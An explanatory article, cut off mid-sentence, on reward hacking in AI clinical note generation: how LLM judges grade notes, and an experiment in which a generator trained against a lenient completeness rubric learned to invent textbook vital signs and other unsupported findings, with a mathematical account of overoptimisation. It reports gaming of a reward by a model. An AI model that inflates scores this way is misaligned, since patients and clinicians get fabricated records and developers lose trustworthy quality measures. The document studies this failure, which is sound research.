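# Reward hacking in clinical note generation: how errors by LLM judges make AI-written notes look better than they are

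## How are AI-written clinical notes produced, graded and used for training?

An AI scribe is software that drafts a clinical note, the written record of a medical visit, from the conversation between clinician and patient. Because physicians' time is expensive, developers increasingly use a second large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to grade the drafts. They can also train the scribe to earn higher scores from this LLM judge. If the judge repeatedly makes the same mistake, that training can teach the scribe to exploit it, so scores rise while the quality of the notes stays the same or falls. Researchers call this reward hacking.

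### From the conversation to the signed note

In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025) describe how a commercial scribe made by Suki, where some of them worked, produces notes. The software pulls information about the patient and the appointment from the electronic health record, the clinic's database of patient files, and transcribes the audio. Language models then turn the transcript and the background information into a structured note that suits the clinician's specialty. The clinician reads, corrects and signs the draft, which then becomes part of the medical record.

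Errors can arise before a language model starts writing. *ACI-BENCH* (Yim, Fu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which speech recognition software transcribed hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney, as "high flow nephrosis". A note generator that works only from the transcript cannot check it against the audio.

Clinics lay out their notes in different ways, but many use some version of the SOAP format: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (what the examination and tests show), assessment (what the clinician thinks is going on) and plan. Take an invented visit. A woman of 61 has had a dry cough for three weeks, since she started lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. She mentions in passing that she takes ibuprofen most days for her knee. The doctor listens to her chest, remarks that the lungs are clear and reads out last week's normal kidney test. The doctor then tells her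 that the lisinopril is probably causing the cough, switches her to another drug, losartan, and asks her to repeat the blood tests in two weeks. A faithful note might read:

- Subjective: Dry cough for three weeks, began after starting lisinopril. Takes ibuprofen most days for knee pain.
- Objective: Lungs clear. Kidney function normal last week.
- Assessment: Cough, probably a side effect of lisinopril.
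- Plan: Stop lisinopril, start losartan. Repeat blood tests in two weeks.

Adding "Blood pressure 132/84" to the draft would be a fabrication, because nobody stated a reading. If the draft left out the ibuprofen, that would be a serious omission, because ibuprofen taken with losartan can harm the kidneys. Either draft would look normal to someone who had not heard the visit.

What counts as a fabrication depends on what the grader accepts as the source. In a real clinic, the blood pressure might come from the health record without anybody saying it aloud. Yim and colleagues faced this problem when they built ACI-Bench, a public set of 207 doctor–patient conversations with matching notes, which researchers use to test note generators. Medical experts wrote some of the conversations, and a doctor and a volunteer acted out the rest. The material began as marketing demonstrations, and its notes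 contained vital signs, examination findings and stock phrases such as "All questions were answered" that had no basis in the conversation. Four annotators with medical backgrounds marked the unsupported text, and Yim and colleagues deleted it but left some where deleting it would have spoiled the note.

ACI-Bench is tidier than data from real clinics. An automatic note generator drafted its reference notes, which experts then checked and rewrote. Its great advantage is that anyone can use it, whereas real recordings are private and companies don't share their collections. The average conversation is about 1,300 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and the average note is about 490. The note has to leave out most of what people say, so deciding which facts matter is a large part of writing it.

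### Who reads the notes, and how common AI scribes are

The next clinician to see the woman with the cough will look in the note for the reason she stopped lisinopril. The patient may read it too. Billing staff also work from the note. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* that the list of the patient's problems is critical for medical coding and insurance. In a malpractice case, a court may treat the note as evidence of what happened. Few of these readers were at the visit, so the clinician who signs the note is usually the last person who could notice that a sentence is false or missing.

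The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 28% of responding US physicians used AI for billing codes, medical charts or visit notes in January and early February 2026, up from 21% in 2024. That category is wider than AI scribes, but Doximity, a professional network for physicians, got nearly the same figure when it asked specifically about voice-based documentation tools such as scribes: 29% in January 2026, up from 20% in April 2025.

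Hospital figures look much higher. According to *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026), 62.6% of the 2,784 US hospitals on Epic, the country's largest health record system, had adopted an ambient AI scribe by June 2025. But that count includes every hospital whose parent organisation had installed a scribe or was still installing one, and it doesn't measure how many clinicians use it. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* describes a comparison that included more than 1,800 scribe users, of whom only 32% used the software in more than half of their visits.

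Estimates of how many Australian general practitioners use AI scribes depend on how the question is worded. *GPs' AI scribe use doubles in one year* (Wisbey, 2025) reported that 40% of the general practitioners who answered a November 2025 poll were using scribes in their practice. The Medical Republic's *How many GPs are actually using AI scribes?* puts routine personal use closer to 20%.

### Why developers turned to LLM judges

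The signing clinician already reviews every note, but a developer comparing two versions of a scribe needs consistent grades on many notes from people who have checked them against the transcript. Grading this way is slow. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of LLM judges in healthcare, cites a study in which physicians took around ten minutes to grade one summary of a patient's records and an LLM judge took 22 seconds. In another study it cites, three clinicians spent a total of 1,618 hours checking 13,290 statements from hospital summaries against the patients' records, or about seven minutes of clinician time per statement.

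Having physicians grade all the notes needed for training is impractical. If a developer wants grades for four draft notes from each of 5,000 visits, and each draft takes ten minutes to grade, the work would take more than 3,300 hours of physician time. The next version of the scribe would need a new set of grades.

Physicians also grade differently from one another. Palm and colleagues found that one of their two cardiology reviewers was a "hard grader" who consistently gave lower scores than everyone else. Averaging two reviewers' scores is a reasonable fix in a study of 97 visits, but it doubles the cost of grading.

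Before LLM judges, the inexpensive way to grade AI-written notes was to count matching words. ROUGE, the best-known such measure, calculates how much of the wording of a human-written reference note reappears in the machine's note. If the reference says "Patient denies chest pain", a draft that says "Patient reports chest pain" matches three of the four words but means the opposite. A correct draft that says "No pain in the chest" matches only two. Using longer texts and matching longer word sequences reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because ROUGE doesn't account for which words matter clinically.

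This happens with real notes as well. Genovese and colleagues describe an experiment in which two note generators scored nearly the same on ROUGE and on an automatic factuality measure. Human reviewers read 40 notes and found that one generator contradicted itself far less often about the patient's age, sex and body parts. Newer measures compare meanings using a language model's internal representations of the text, but Yim and colleagues noted that many of these measures could process only about 512 tokens at a time. A full ACI-Bench note and its reference are usually longer than that together.

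### What an LLM judge does

An LLM judge is usually an ordinary language model with careful instructions. The developer gives it the note, a rubric (a written list of criteria and points) and often the transcript, and asks for a verdict in a fixed form. Li, Li and colleagues reviewed 134 studies that used such judges on medical tasks in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) and found instructions of this sort in nearly all of them. They report that the judges' agreement with human experts was often moderate to strong but varied a lot from task to task.

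The verdict can be a score, a choice or a label. A score might rate a note's completeness from 1 to 5. The developer can track scores over time, but if nearly every note gets a 4, they barely show which notes are better. For a choice, the judge compares two notes from the same visit and picks one. This can separate notes that would both have scored 4, but the judge picks one even when both are bad. A label marks a note as pass or fail, for instance on whether it contains any statement that the transcript does not support. Labels suit safety checks, but a note with one fabrication and a note with five both fail, so removing four of the five does not change the label.

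The grading format can change which notes come out ahead. Palm and colleagues had clinicians compare AI-written notes with notes that physicians had written from the same recordings. The physicians' notes had a slightly higher average item score, 4.25 to 4.20 out of 5. But when the same reviewers picked the note they preferred, they chose the AI note 47% of the time and the physician's note 39% of the time, and were undecided for the rest. The graders were human, so this discrepancy is not specific to LLM judges. Overall preference and average item score are different measurements, and a developer has to decide which one to optimize.

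Many rubrics borrow from instruments that medical researchers designed for human graders. The Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, or PDQI-9, has nine items, each with a rating from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"):

| Item | What the grader considers |
|---|---|
| Up to date | Does the note include the latest results and recommendations? |
| Accurate | Is it true and free of incorrect information? |
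| Thorough | Does it cover every issue that matters to the patient? |
| Useful | Is the information relevant and valuable? |
| Organized | Does the structure help the reader follow the patient's course? |
| Comprehensible | Is it clear and unambiguous? |
| Succinct | Is it brief, without repetition? |
| Synthesized | Does it reflect an understanding of the patient and a plan? |
| Internally consistent | Does every part agree with the others? |

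Palm and colleagues dropped the item "up to date", which they considered irrelevant to scribes. They added items on fairness and fit with the specialty, and a separate yes-or-no question about hallucination (content that a model makes up).

The Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument (PDSQI-9) is related to the PDQI-9 but is used to grade summaries of many documents from a patient's record. Its nine items also cover accuracy, thoroughness and organisation, and one is about citations, which let a reader trace a statement to its source document. A scribe's note has one main source, the conversation, so results from one instrument may not hold for the other.

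Only one of the nine PDQI-9 items directly measures whether the note is true. A grader needs the transcript to rate that item, but can rate organisation, clarity and brevity from the note alone. Averaging the items also lets gains elsewhere offset a loss of accuracy. A note that falls from 5 to 3 on accuracy but gains one point each on organisation and comprehensibility keeps the same average. A physician would be unlikely to accept that trade, but a training procedure that uses only the average rewards both versions equally.

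### What developers do with the score

Reporting a judge's score is the least risky way to use it. If the judge is wrong, the developer has a misleading number and perhaps a misleading advertisement, but the notes don't change.

A developer can also have the generator write several drafts of each note and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. Wang and colleagues studied this using a reward model (a model that outputs a score) that they trained on notes with planted errors. In one experiment with physician readers, a generator wrote 2,000 notes for a single conversation and the reward model picked the best. The reward model estimates the probability that each sentence is correct, then multiplies these probabilities together, which tends to lower the scores of longer notes. If every sentence has a 98% chance of being correct, a ten-sentence note scores about 0.82 and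 a twenty-sentence note about 0.67, even if the longer note is better. Wang and colleagues added checks for completeness to keep the model from favouring short, incomplete notes.

Their reward model was also much better at catching errors than at predicting physicians' preferences. On one set of notes from a generator it had not trained on, it picked the correct version over versions with planted errors 98.8% of the time. It picked the physician's favourite out of three notes 56.2% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

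Best-of-N does not change the generator, so a mistaken judge can only promote drafts that the generator would have produced anyway. The third use of the score is as the reward in post-training, which is further training of an existing language model. This removes that limit because the score changes the model that writes every future note. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) call it common to post-train language models against LLM judges and other cheap stand-ins for human opinion. Several of them work at Abridge, which sells one of the three scribes most common in Epic hospitals, but their remark is about language models in general and does not establish which companies train their scribes this way.

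### How training uses the score

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is one of two training methods that matter for the experiments on clinical notes. The generator writes two notes for the same visit, and the judge picks one as better. Training then makes the chosen note more probable and the rejected note less probable, relative to a frozen copy of the original model. In the basic version, the developer collects all the judge's choices before training begins.

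Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) trains the generator on the judge's scores, and the judge grades new notes as the generator changes. For one visit, the generator might write four notes that the judge scores 6, 7, 7 and 8, an average of 7. Training makes the 8-point note more probable and the 6-point note less probable, then repeats the process for another visit with the slightly altered generator. If the 8-point note earned its extra point by reporting a normal heart examination that never took place, which the judge counted as thoroughness, the update makes invented examinations a little more likely.

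In their usual forms both methods also hold the generator back from drifting too far from the base model, the generator as it was before this training. Dandapanthula and colleagues write the goal as maximising

$$\text{average score} \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\times\text{distance from the base model},$$

where the distance is a standard measure of how much the probabilities of different outputs have changed (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The number β is the optimisation pressure. When β is small, drifting is expensive and the notes stay close to what they were. When β is large, the generator can change a great deal for a modest gain in score. Nothing in the formula refers to the patient or the transcript. They enter only through the score.

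### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the score that training rewards without achieving what the score was meant to measure, or while harming it. Dandapanthula and colleagues describe it as a model scoring well with the stand-in grader but poorly on the true objective. They connect it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim at it. Reward hacking does not require intent. In the heart examination example, the generator only became more likely to write what had scored well.

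To show reward hacking, we have to compare notes from before and after training, because language models fabricate and omit things even when no judge is involved. A base model that invents a blood pressure reading has made an ordinary error. If invented readings appear in 2% of notes before training and 10% afterwards, and the judge gives notes with invented readings higher scores, the case for reward hacking is strong. If the rate is 2% both times, training did not cause the problem, though it also failed to fix it.

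A judge can be unreliable without being hackable. Suppose a judge's scores are off by a point at random, too high as often as too low, whatever the note contains. Over thousands of notes these errors mostly cancel out, so training is slower and needs more data, but the generator isn't pushed in any particular direction. In best-of-N, random errors do make the chosen draft look better than it is, because a lucky score helps a draft win, but grading the winner again removes this bias. A judge that gives every note one point too many does no harm in training, because the extra point cancels out when DPO compares two notes and when GRPO subtracts the group average. It would still inflate a published quality score.

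A judge's errors are dangerous when they depend on something the generator can change. For example, a judge that adds a point for each extra examination finding, supported or not, rewards the generator for adding findings in every training batch. This judge can still look accurate when tested on ordinary notes if the base model rarely invents findings.

A rising score from the training judge is therefore weak evidence on its own that the notes have improved. To detect reward hacking, a researcher needs notes on the same visits from the base model and from the judge-optimised model, which is the generator after training. A reference reviewer, whose grades the study treats as true, then grades both sets. If the judge's score rises while the reviewer's grade stays flat or falls, the generator has learned to raise the score without improving the notes. Clinicians are the obvious reviewers, but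 studies adopted LLM judges because clinicians are expensive, so some use a stronger language model as the reviewer instead. This is cheaper, but if the stronger model misses the same errors as the judge, both grades will rise and reward hacking will look like improvement.

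## What happens when a note generator is trained to please a completeness judge?

In one of the ACI-Bench conversations, a doctor asks a voice assistant to show the patient's vital signs and says they "look completely normal", but nobody reads out the numbers. Dandapanthula and colleagues trained a note generator to score well with an LLM judge that grades notes for completeness. The generator's note for this visit lists a blood pressure of 120/80 mmHg, a heart rate of 72, a respiratory rate of 16, a temperature of 98.6°F and an oxygen saturation of 98% on room air.

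The judge received the transcript along with the note and still gave the note 18 points out of 18, with full marks for vital signs. The reference reviewer, a stronger language model, gave the same note 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, meaning it needs substantial corrections. The reviewer found six invented vital values (presumably counting blood pressure as two) and twelve unsupported claims.

The invented values are the ones a textbook gives for a healthy adult, so a doctor who has just seen normal vital signs could easily sign the draft without noticing them. They can still mislead a later doctor. Suppose the screen showed a blood pressure of 128/78, and a year later the patient's reading is 138/84. The later doctor will compare 138 with the invented 120 and see a rise of 18 points in the upper number, when the real rise was 10.

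### How the experiment worked

The generator was Qwen3-4B, a small language model with freely downloadable weights. Its instructions listed the sections every note should have, including "VITAL SIGNS", and limited the content to what somebody had stated in the visit. These two instructions are in tension when nobody states any vital signs.

The judge was Qwen3-8B, a model from the same family with about twice as many parameters. Its rubric had nine elements: chief complaint, history of the present illness, review of systems (questions about the patient's other symptoms), past history and medications, vital signs, physical examination, test results, assessment, and plan. The judge scored each element 0 if it was absent from the note, 1 if it was partially documented, and 2 if it was fully documented. The reward was the total divided by 18.

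The rubric's only criterion for vital signs was "Vital signs documented". The judge got the transcript "for context", but no item deducted points for a false statement. The doctor who saw the woman with the cough never mentioned her blood pressure, so a faithful note of her visit would get 0 out of 2 for vital signs and could never score more than 16. Adding a made-up "Blood pressure 132/84" would earn the note a point or two.

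Dandapanthula and colleagues used 16 ACI-Bench visits for training and another 16 for testing. The base model wrote 16 notes for each training visit, 256 in all, and the judge graded them. For each visit, the researchers paired the best note with the worst and the second best with the second worst, which gave 32 comparisons. They then ran DPO for 32, 64 or 128 updates, with two randomly drawn comparisons in each update. After 128 updates, the generator had trained on each comparison about eight times on average.

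The generator learned only from the judge's ranking of notes that the base model had already written. If anything, that should make the judge harder to exploit than in GRPO, where a new trick is rewarded as soon as the generator finds it.

GPT-5.6 Terra stood in for physicians as the reference reviewer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) presents Terra as a balanced model for everyday work, one tier below the flagship, Sol. Terra compared each note with the transcript, rated its quality from 0 to 1, and counted factual errors, unsupported claims and invented numbers for vital signs. A note with three or more of these invented numbers counted as a severe fabrication. An invented finding such as "normal pulse" did not count towards the three because it contains no number.

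Grading against the transcript was a sound choice because ACI-Bench's own reference notes are not fully reliable. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited 45 of them against their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note.

### Training against the original judge

Dandapanthula and colleagues trained one generator against the judge with its original rubric. After 64 updates, its notes on the test visits averaged 0.528 in quality, compared with 0.651 for the base model. Fifteen of its 64 notes were severe fabrications, up from one in 64 for the base model.

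This side experiment used a single training run, so we don't know how much the result would vary from run to run. But the increase from one note to fifteen is large, and it happened even though, at the base model's rate, probably only about four of the 256 notes in the training pool contained severe fabrications. Notes with one or two invented values may have pushed the generator in the same direction.

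### Training after an ordinary revision of the rubric

In the main experiment, the researchers tried to improve the judge before training with it. Developers commonly do this by checking a judge against expert grades and adjusting its rubric, and the researchers imitated that process with Terra in place of the expert. Terra graded eight notes from the base model, each from a different training visit. GPT-5.6 Sol then received the transcripts, the notes, and the grades from both the judge and Terra, and rewrote the rubric. Sol could change any part of it, but had to justify each substantive change with a disagreement between the judge and Terra on those eight notes.

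The researchers did this three times with different random seeds and trained a generator against each revised judge. They also had the original judge grade the resulting notes so that the runs could be compared by the same standard. The table pools the three runs, with 95% intervals in brackets. The first row covers 64 notes from the base model, and each other row covers 192.

| Updates | Original judge's score | Reference quality | Severe fabrications |
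|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.830 (0.785–0.872) | 0.651 (0.608–0.693) | 1.6% (0.0–4.7%) |
| 32 | 0.839 (0.796–0.877) | 0.663 (0.608–0.711) | 0.5% (0.0–2.1%) |
| 64 | 0.860 (0.822–0.891) | 0.589 (0.547–0.625) | 15.1% (4.7–27.6%) |
| 128 | 0.875 (0.843–0.905) | 0.563 (0.505–0.623) | 19.8% (4.7–42.2%) |

The original judge's score rose by 0.045, less than one point out of 18. A developer watching it would have seen a small, steady improvement, while reference quality fell by about twice as much and severe fabrications went from rare to appearing in one note in five. The revised judges' scores would not have warned the developer either, because after 128 updates each judge scored notes from the generator trained against it above the base model's.

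At 32 updates, quality was slightly up and severe fabrications were slightly down, but both changes were within the noise. The damage appeared somewhere between 32 and 64 updates, so a developer who checked carefully at 32 and then kept training would have missed it.

The problem extended beyond vital signs. After 64 updates, the notes averaged 6.7 unsupported claims each, and after 128 updates, all three generators made more such claims than the base model.

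The interval for severe fabrications at 128 updates is very wide (4.7% to 42.2%), mostly because one run was much worse than the other two and produced 26 of the 38 severe fabrications. The other two runs together produced 12 in 128 notes, or about 9%, which is still several times the base model's rate. Quality ended below the base model's in all three runs. It therefore seems fairly safe to conclude that training made the notes worse, but the estimate of one note in five could easily be off by a factor of two.

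The random seed used in training alone makes a visible difference. In one of the three runs, 13 of 64 notes were severe fabrications after 64 updates. Two more generators, trained with the same revised rubric but different seeds, produced 15 in 128, a little over half the rate. The run with the original rubric used the same seed as the first run and produced 15 in 64, so a comparison of those two runs alone would suggest that revising the rubric achieved almost nothing.

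### The same failure with older models

Dandapanthula and colleagues also ran the experiment with an earlier generation of models, using Qwen2.5-14B as the generator and Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. This judge was nine times the size of the one in the main experiment and used the same original rubric. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was the reference reviewer and also edited the rubric. As reviewer, it was told to act as an experienced physician and rate from 0 to 18 how acceptable the note was for the patient's chart. Each row of the table covers 1,600 notes.

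| Generator | Reference score (0–18) | Any substantive fabrication | Severe fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12.36 | 71.9% | 0.81% (0.48–1.39%) |
| Trained against the original judge | 10.25 | 90.3% | 22.12% (20.2–24.2%) |
| Trained after the ordinary revision | 10.70 | 90.3% | 17.38% (15.6–19.3%) |

The number of notes with severe fabrications rose from 13 to 354 after training with the original judge, and to 278 with the revised one. Claude found some substantive fabrication in nearly three quarters of the base model's notes, so the problem was already common before training. Training made it worse and also increased invented vital signs, which the base model had almost never produced.

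The revision failed here because the editor saw only one disagreement in its eight notes and fixed it by adding a penalty to the rubric's item on the plan. It left the item on vital signs unchanged. Severe fabrications appear in fewer than 1% of the base model's notes, so a random sample of eight will contain none about 94% of the time.

The narrow intervals in this table are a little misleading. They treat the 1,600 notes as independent and describe a single training run for each judge, so they leave out the variation between runs, which was large in the main experiment. The replication does add a different reviewer from a different company, which makes it unlikely that the result comes from a quirk of Terra's.

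### How much depends on the reference reviewer?

No clinician graded any of these notes, and Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that their quality scores do not establish that a note is clinically accurate. This limitation matters more for some results than for others.

Fox and colleagues tested eight designs of LLM judge on 495 pairs of notes that differed by one planted error. When the error was an added or altered fact, the judges ranked the flawed note below the clean one 79% to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. When the error was an omission, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, where 50% is chance. If Terra has the same weakness, its counts of invented vital values are much more trustworthy than its quality scores, which are also supposed to reflect what a note leaves out. Training could have made the notes more or less complete without Terra detecting the change.

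Invented numbers are also among the easiest errors to verify, because a reader without medical training can check whether anyone says the heart rate in the transcript.

The fall in quality is also weaker evidence because part of it is the rise in fabrications counted a second time. Terra was instructed never to reward invented vital values. A physician might also weigh the errors differently. Writing 120/80 after the doctor has called the vital signs normal is bad practice, but writing it when nobody took a reading is worse, and both count equally here. Physicians would have to grade the notes to establish how much worse they had become for patient care.

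Terra's grades guided the revision, and Terra also graded the result. Any bias from this should have favoured the revised judge, but the revision still failed.

### How far the result carries over to real scribes

The test set is small, with only sixteen visits, and the conversations are scripted or acted. The choice of vital signs also partly reflects the dataset, which lacks the health records that would normally supply them. Yim and colleagues count 67 visits in the part of the dataset that the experiment used. In 20 of them, the doctor gives commands to a voice assistant, as in the example above, and can read information off a screen without saying it aloud.

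A commercial scribe with access to the health record could copy the real readings, so it would have less to gain by inventing them. The incentive to invent examination findings and denials of symptoms would remain, because these usually reach the note only if somebody says them.

Dandapanthula and colleagues were proposing a better way to choose the notes that experts grade, and they wanted it to beat the ordinary revision. To test this, they needed a judge with a serious flaw, so they wrote a rubric that had one. That is a fair way to show that the failure can happen, but it doesn't show how often it happens in products that clinics use.

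### Is it the judge's error or the rubric's?

There is a good case that the judge applied the rubric correctly. The rubric item was "Vital signs documented", and the note did document vital signs. On this view, whoever wrote the rubric made the mistake, and adding one sentence to it would fix the problem.

The revised rubrics test that, because at least one of them contained the missing sentence. In the run that produced 13 severe fabrications in 64 notes, the new rubric item gave credit only for vital information "actually supplied". It also specified that a remark such as "Vitals normal" does not justify inventing individual values, but the generator trained against this judge still invented them.

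The scoring rules explain much of this. A false claim capped an item's score at 1, and the judge could lower it to 0 if the invention was pervasive. But a note that left vital signs blank because the visit supplied none also got 0, while one that filled them in with invented numbers could get 1. If the doctor had called the vital signs normal, a note that faithfully reported this got partial credit, which was also 1. So although the rubric prohibited invention, a note with invented vital signs scored at least as well as an honest one unless the judge chose to give it 0.

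It is also possible that Qwen3-8B often missed the inventions and gave full marks. But the same model did much better with a rubric that was written from better-chosen notes and gave 0 for any invented set of vital signs, so the original rubric seems to have caused most of the problem in this experiment. The replication is consistent with this, since a much larger judge using the original rubric rewarded the same inventions.

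Better wording won't fix every judge, though. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) tested whether LLM judges could distinguish medical chatbot answers that clinicians had labelled complete from those labelled incomplete. More detailed rubrics made the judges call more answers incomplete, but barely improved their ability to tell which ones were. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5, they scored between 0.49 and 0.66. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), which compared original medical answers with versions containing hallucinations, found that adding criteria can help only if they bear on the difference between the two. A rule against invented vital signs helps because a judge can look for the number in the transcript, but a rule against leaving out important facts, such as the ibuprofen in the earlier example, may only make the judge stricter with every note.

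An undeserved point has the same effect on the generator whether it came from the judge's error or a flaw in the rubric. The original rubric had the same flaw in several places. A developer who fixed only the line on vital signs would still be rewarding invented findings under "Physical examination findings by system", and an invented "heart sounds normal" contains no number to search for.

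## Why does training turn a rare grading error into a common one?

In the clinical experiment, severe fabrications rose from one note in 64 to about one in five, although each judge's rubric stayed the same throughout its training run. The generator learned to write more of the kind of notes that the judge graded too leniently. A short calculation shows why this change can be so large.

### From a gap in score to a gap in frequency

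The goal of training is to maximise the average score minus 1/β times the distance from the base model. Take one visit and two notes, a and b, that the generator could write for it. Let p be a note's probability under the base model, q its probability after training, and s the judge's score on a scale from 0 to 1.

Now move a tiny amount of probability from a to b. The average score changes in proportion to s(b) − s(a), and the distance penalty changes as well. At the best compromise these two changes cancel, because otherwise another small shift would still help:

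$$s(b)-s(a)=\frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log\frac{q(b)}{p(b)}-\log\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}\right]$$

Rearranging gives the odds of the two notes after training:

$$\frac{q(b)}{q(a)}=\frac{p(b)}{p(a)}\times e^{\beta\,(s(b)-s(a))}$$

This holds for every pair of notes. Training therefore multiplies each note's original probability by exp(β × score), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$q(x)=\frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{\sum_y p(y)\,e^{\beta s(y)}}$$

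Only differences in score matter, so adding a point to every note's score has no effect. The effect of these differences is exponential. If a gap in score triples a note's odds at one level of optimisation pressure, it multiplies them by nine at twice the pressure.

### A worked example

Suppose a share ε of the base model's notes contain invented vital signs. The judge scores each of them γ higher than an honest note, and all honest notes get the same score. After training, the share of notes with invented vital signs is

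$$\frac{\varepsilon\,e^{\beta\gamma}}{\varepsilon\,e^{\beta\gamma}+1-\varepsilon}$$

For illustration, let ε be 0.016, close to the base model's rate of severe fabrications, and let γ be 2/18. This γ represents two undeserved points out of 18, the difference between no marks and full marks for vital signs.

| Optimisation pressure β | Notes with invented vital signs | Undeserved points per note, on average |
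|---|---|---|
| 0 (untrained) | 1.6% | 0.03 |
| 10 | 5% | 0.09 |
| 30 | 31% | 0.6 |
| 50 | 81% | 1.6 |

On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge inflates the average score of untrained notes by less than 0.002, which is too little for anyone to notice. But at β = 50, the same judge misgrades four notes in five.

Starting with rarer fabrications helps surprisingly little. In this example, they make up half of all notes at a β of about 37. If they had started out ten times rarer, they would reach half at about 58. Halving the judge's error to one point helps more, because it doubles the β needed to reach half to 74.

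The same arithmetic makes training useful when the judge is right. If the judge deducted two points from each fabricated note, the share at β = 30 would fall from 1.6% to about 0.06%.

### Choosing the best of several drafts

Best-of-N selection can have a similar effect without any training. Suppose a judge always ranks a fabricated note first, and each draft independently has a 1.6% chance of being fabricated. With 16 drafts, the chosen note is honest only if all 16 are, which happens about 77% of the time (0.984^16), so selection returns a fabricated note about 23% of the time. That figure is 6% with four drafts and 64% with 64 drafts.

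When the highest-scoring of N drafts is selected, the size of the judge's error makes no difference, because a draft that leads by a tenth of a point is chosen just as surely as one that leads by two points. Selection can make a fault at most N times as common as it was, a limit that doesn't apply to training.

The clinical experiment combined selection with training. If its judge had ranked a note with a severe fabrication first whenever there was one, three or four of the 16 training visits would probably have had such a note as their top example.

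### Goodhart's law and overoptimisation

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured its effect in language models.

Human grades were too expensive for this, so a reward model with six billion parameters supplied the grades that counted as true. Smaller reward models learned to predict its choices between pairs of answers, and the researchers optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The true score rose at first and then fell, both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-N. For best-of-N, a simple curve fitted the gain in true score:

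$$\text{gain}=d\,(a-b\,d)$$

Here d is the square root of the distance from the base model, and a and b depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b. The researchers chose this curve using data for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Random grading errors can't easily explain the fall in true quality. Gao and colleagues show that if the score is the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise, true quality keeps rising with the score, but more slowly. If the noise varies as much as the true value does, true quality rises by half as much as the score on average. For quality to fall, the errors have to favour particular kinds of output or be more extreme than normally distributed noise.

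*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains an example small enough to show how quality can rise and then fall. A generator has three possible outputs. It produces a good one and a mediocre one 49% of the time each, and a bad one 2% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is partly based on quality and partly on an irrelevant feature that the bad output has in abundance, so the three rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Putting these numbers into the exponential formula gives:

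| β | Average reward | Average true quality | Share of bad outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 2% |
| 30 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 7% |
| 160 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 50% |
| 300 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 94% |

Up to a β of about 30, training mostly replaces mediocre outputs with good ones, which correctly receive a higher reward. Once the mediocre outputs are nearly gone, training starts replacing good outputs with bad ones, because the bad ones receive a higher reward than the good ones. The average reward rises throughout.

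*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that for best-of-N and some related methods, under certain assumptions, true quality can change direction at most once as optimization pressure increases. If quality rises and then falls, the peak is called the hacking threshold. Because there is only one peak, it is fairly easy to find, but only with true grades for outputs at several levels of pressure.

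How far a developer can safely train a model away from the base model also depends on how much data the reward model was trained on. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the distance from the base model or the logarithm of the number of comparisons in that data, whichever is smaller. Ten times as many comparisons would therefore justify only about 2.3 more units of distance. The experiments used reward models trained on another model's preferences, so the numbers don't apply directly to a judge that follows a written rubric.

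The distance penalty doesn't remove the problem. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it had the same effect on true quality as stopping training early, although they warn that this may depend on their settings. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a worse case, in which the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that overratings become rarer only slowly as they get larger. A generator can then get an arbitrarily high reward while staying close to the base model and being no more useful. A rubric with a maximum of 18 points rules out enormous overratings, but the worked example showed that an overrating of two points can be enough for training to make a rare grading error common.

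### Why agreement on typical notes is weak evidence

Developers usually compare a judge's grades with an expert's on a sample that contains each kind of note about as often as the base model writes it. Training makes the notes the judge grades highest far more common, so the old agreement rate applies to a mix of notes the generator no longer produces.

Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, demonstrated this with Sudoku, where a program can check every answer. They trained a small grader on a million completed grids, half labelled valid and half invalid. They planted 500 invalid grids, 0.05% of the total, among those labelled valid. All 500 ended in the digit 7, and no other grid in the data did.

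The grader was 99.3% accurate on test grids from the same source. But when the researchers gave it 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7, it accepted all of them. They then used the grader to train a generator, with a distance penalty. Soon about 85% of the generator's grids ended in 7, and fewer than 15% were valid. When a generator was trained only to imitate the grids labelled valid, including the planted ones, 74.7% of its grids were valid.

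The planted error is artificial, but an accuracy of 99.3% is far better than anyone could expect from a judge of clinical notes.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, work out which errors matter most. They assume that an output's true quality determines its score, and that both are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the base model. If t(u) is the true quality of an output that scores u, the average true quality after training is

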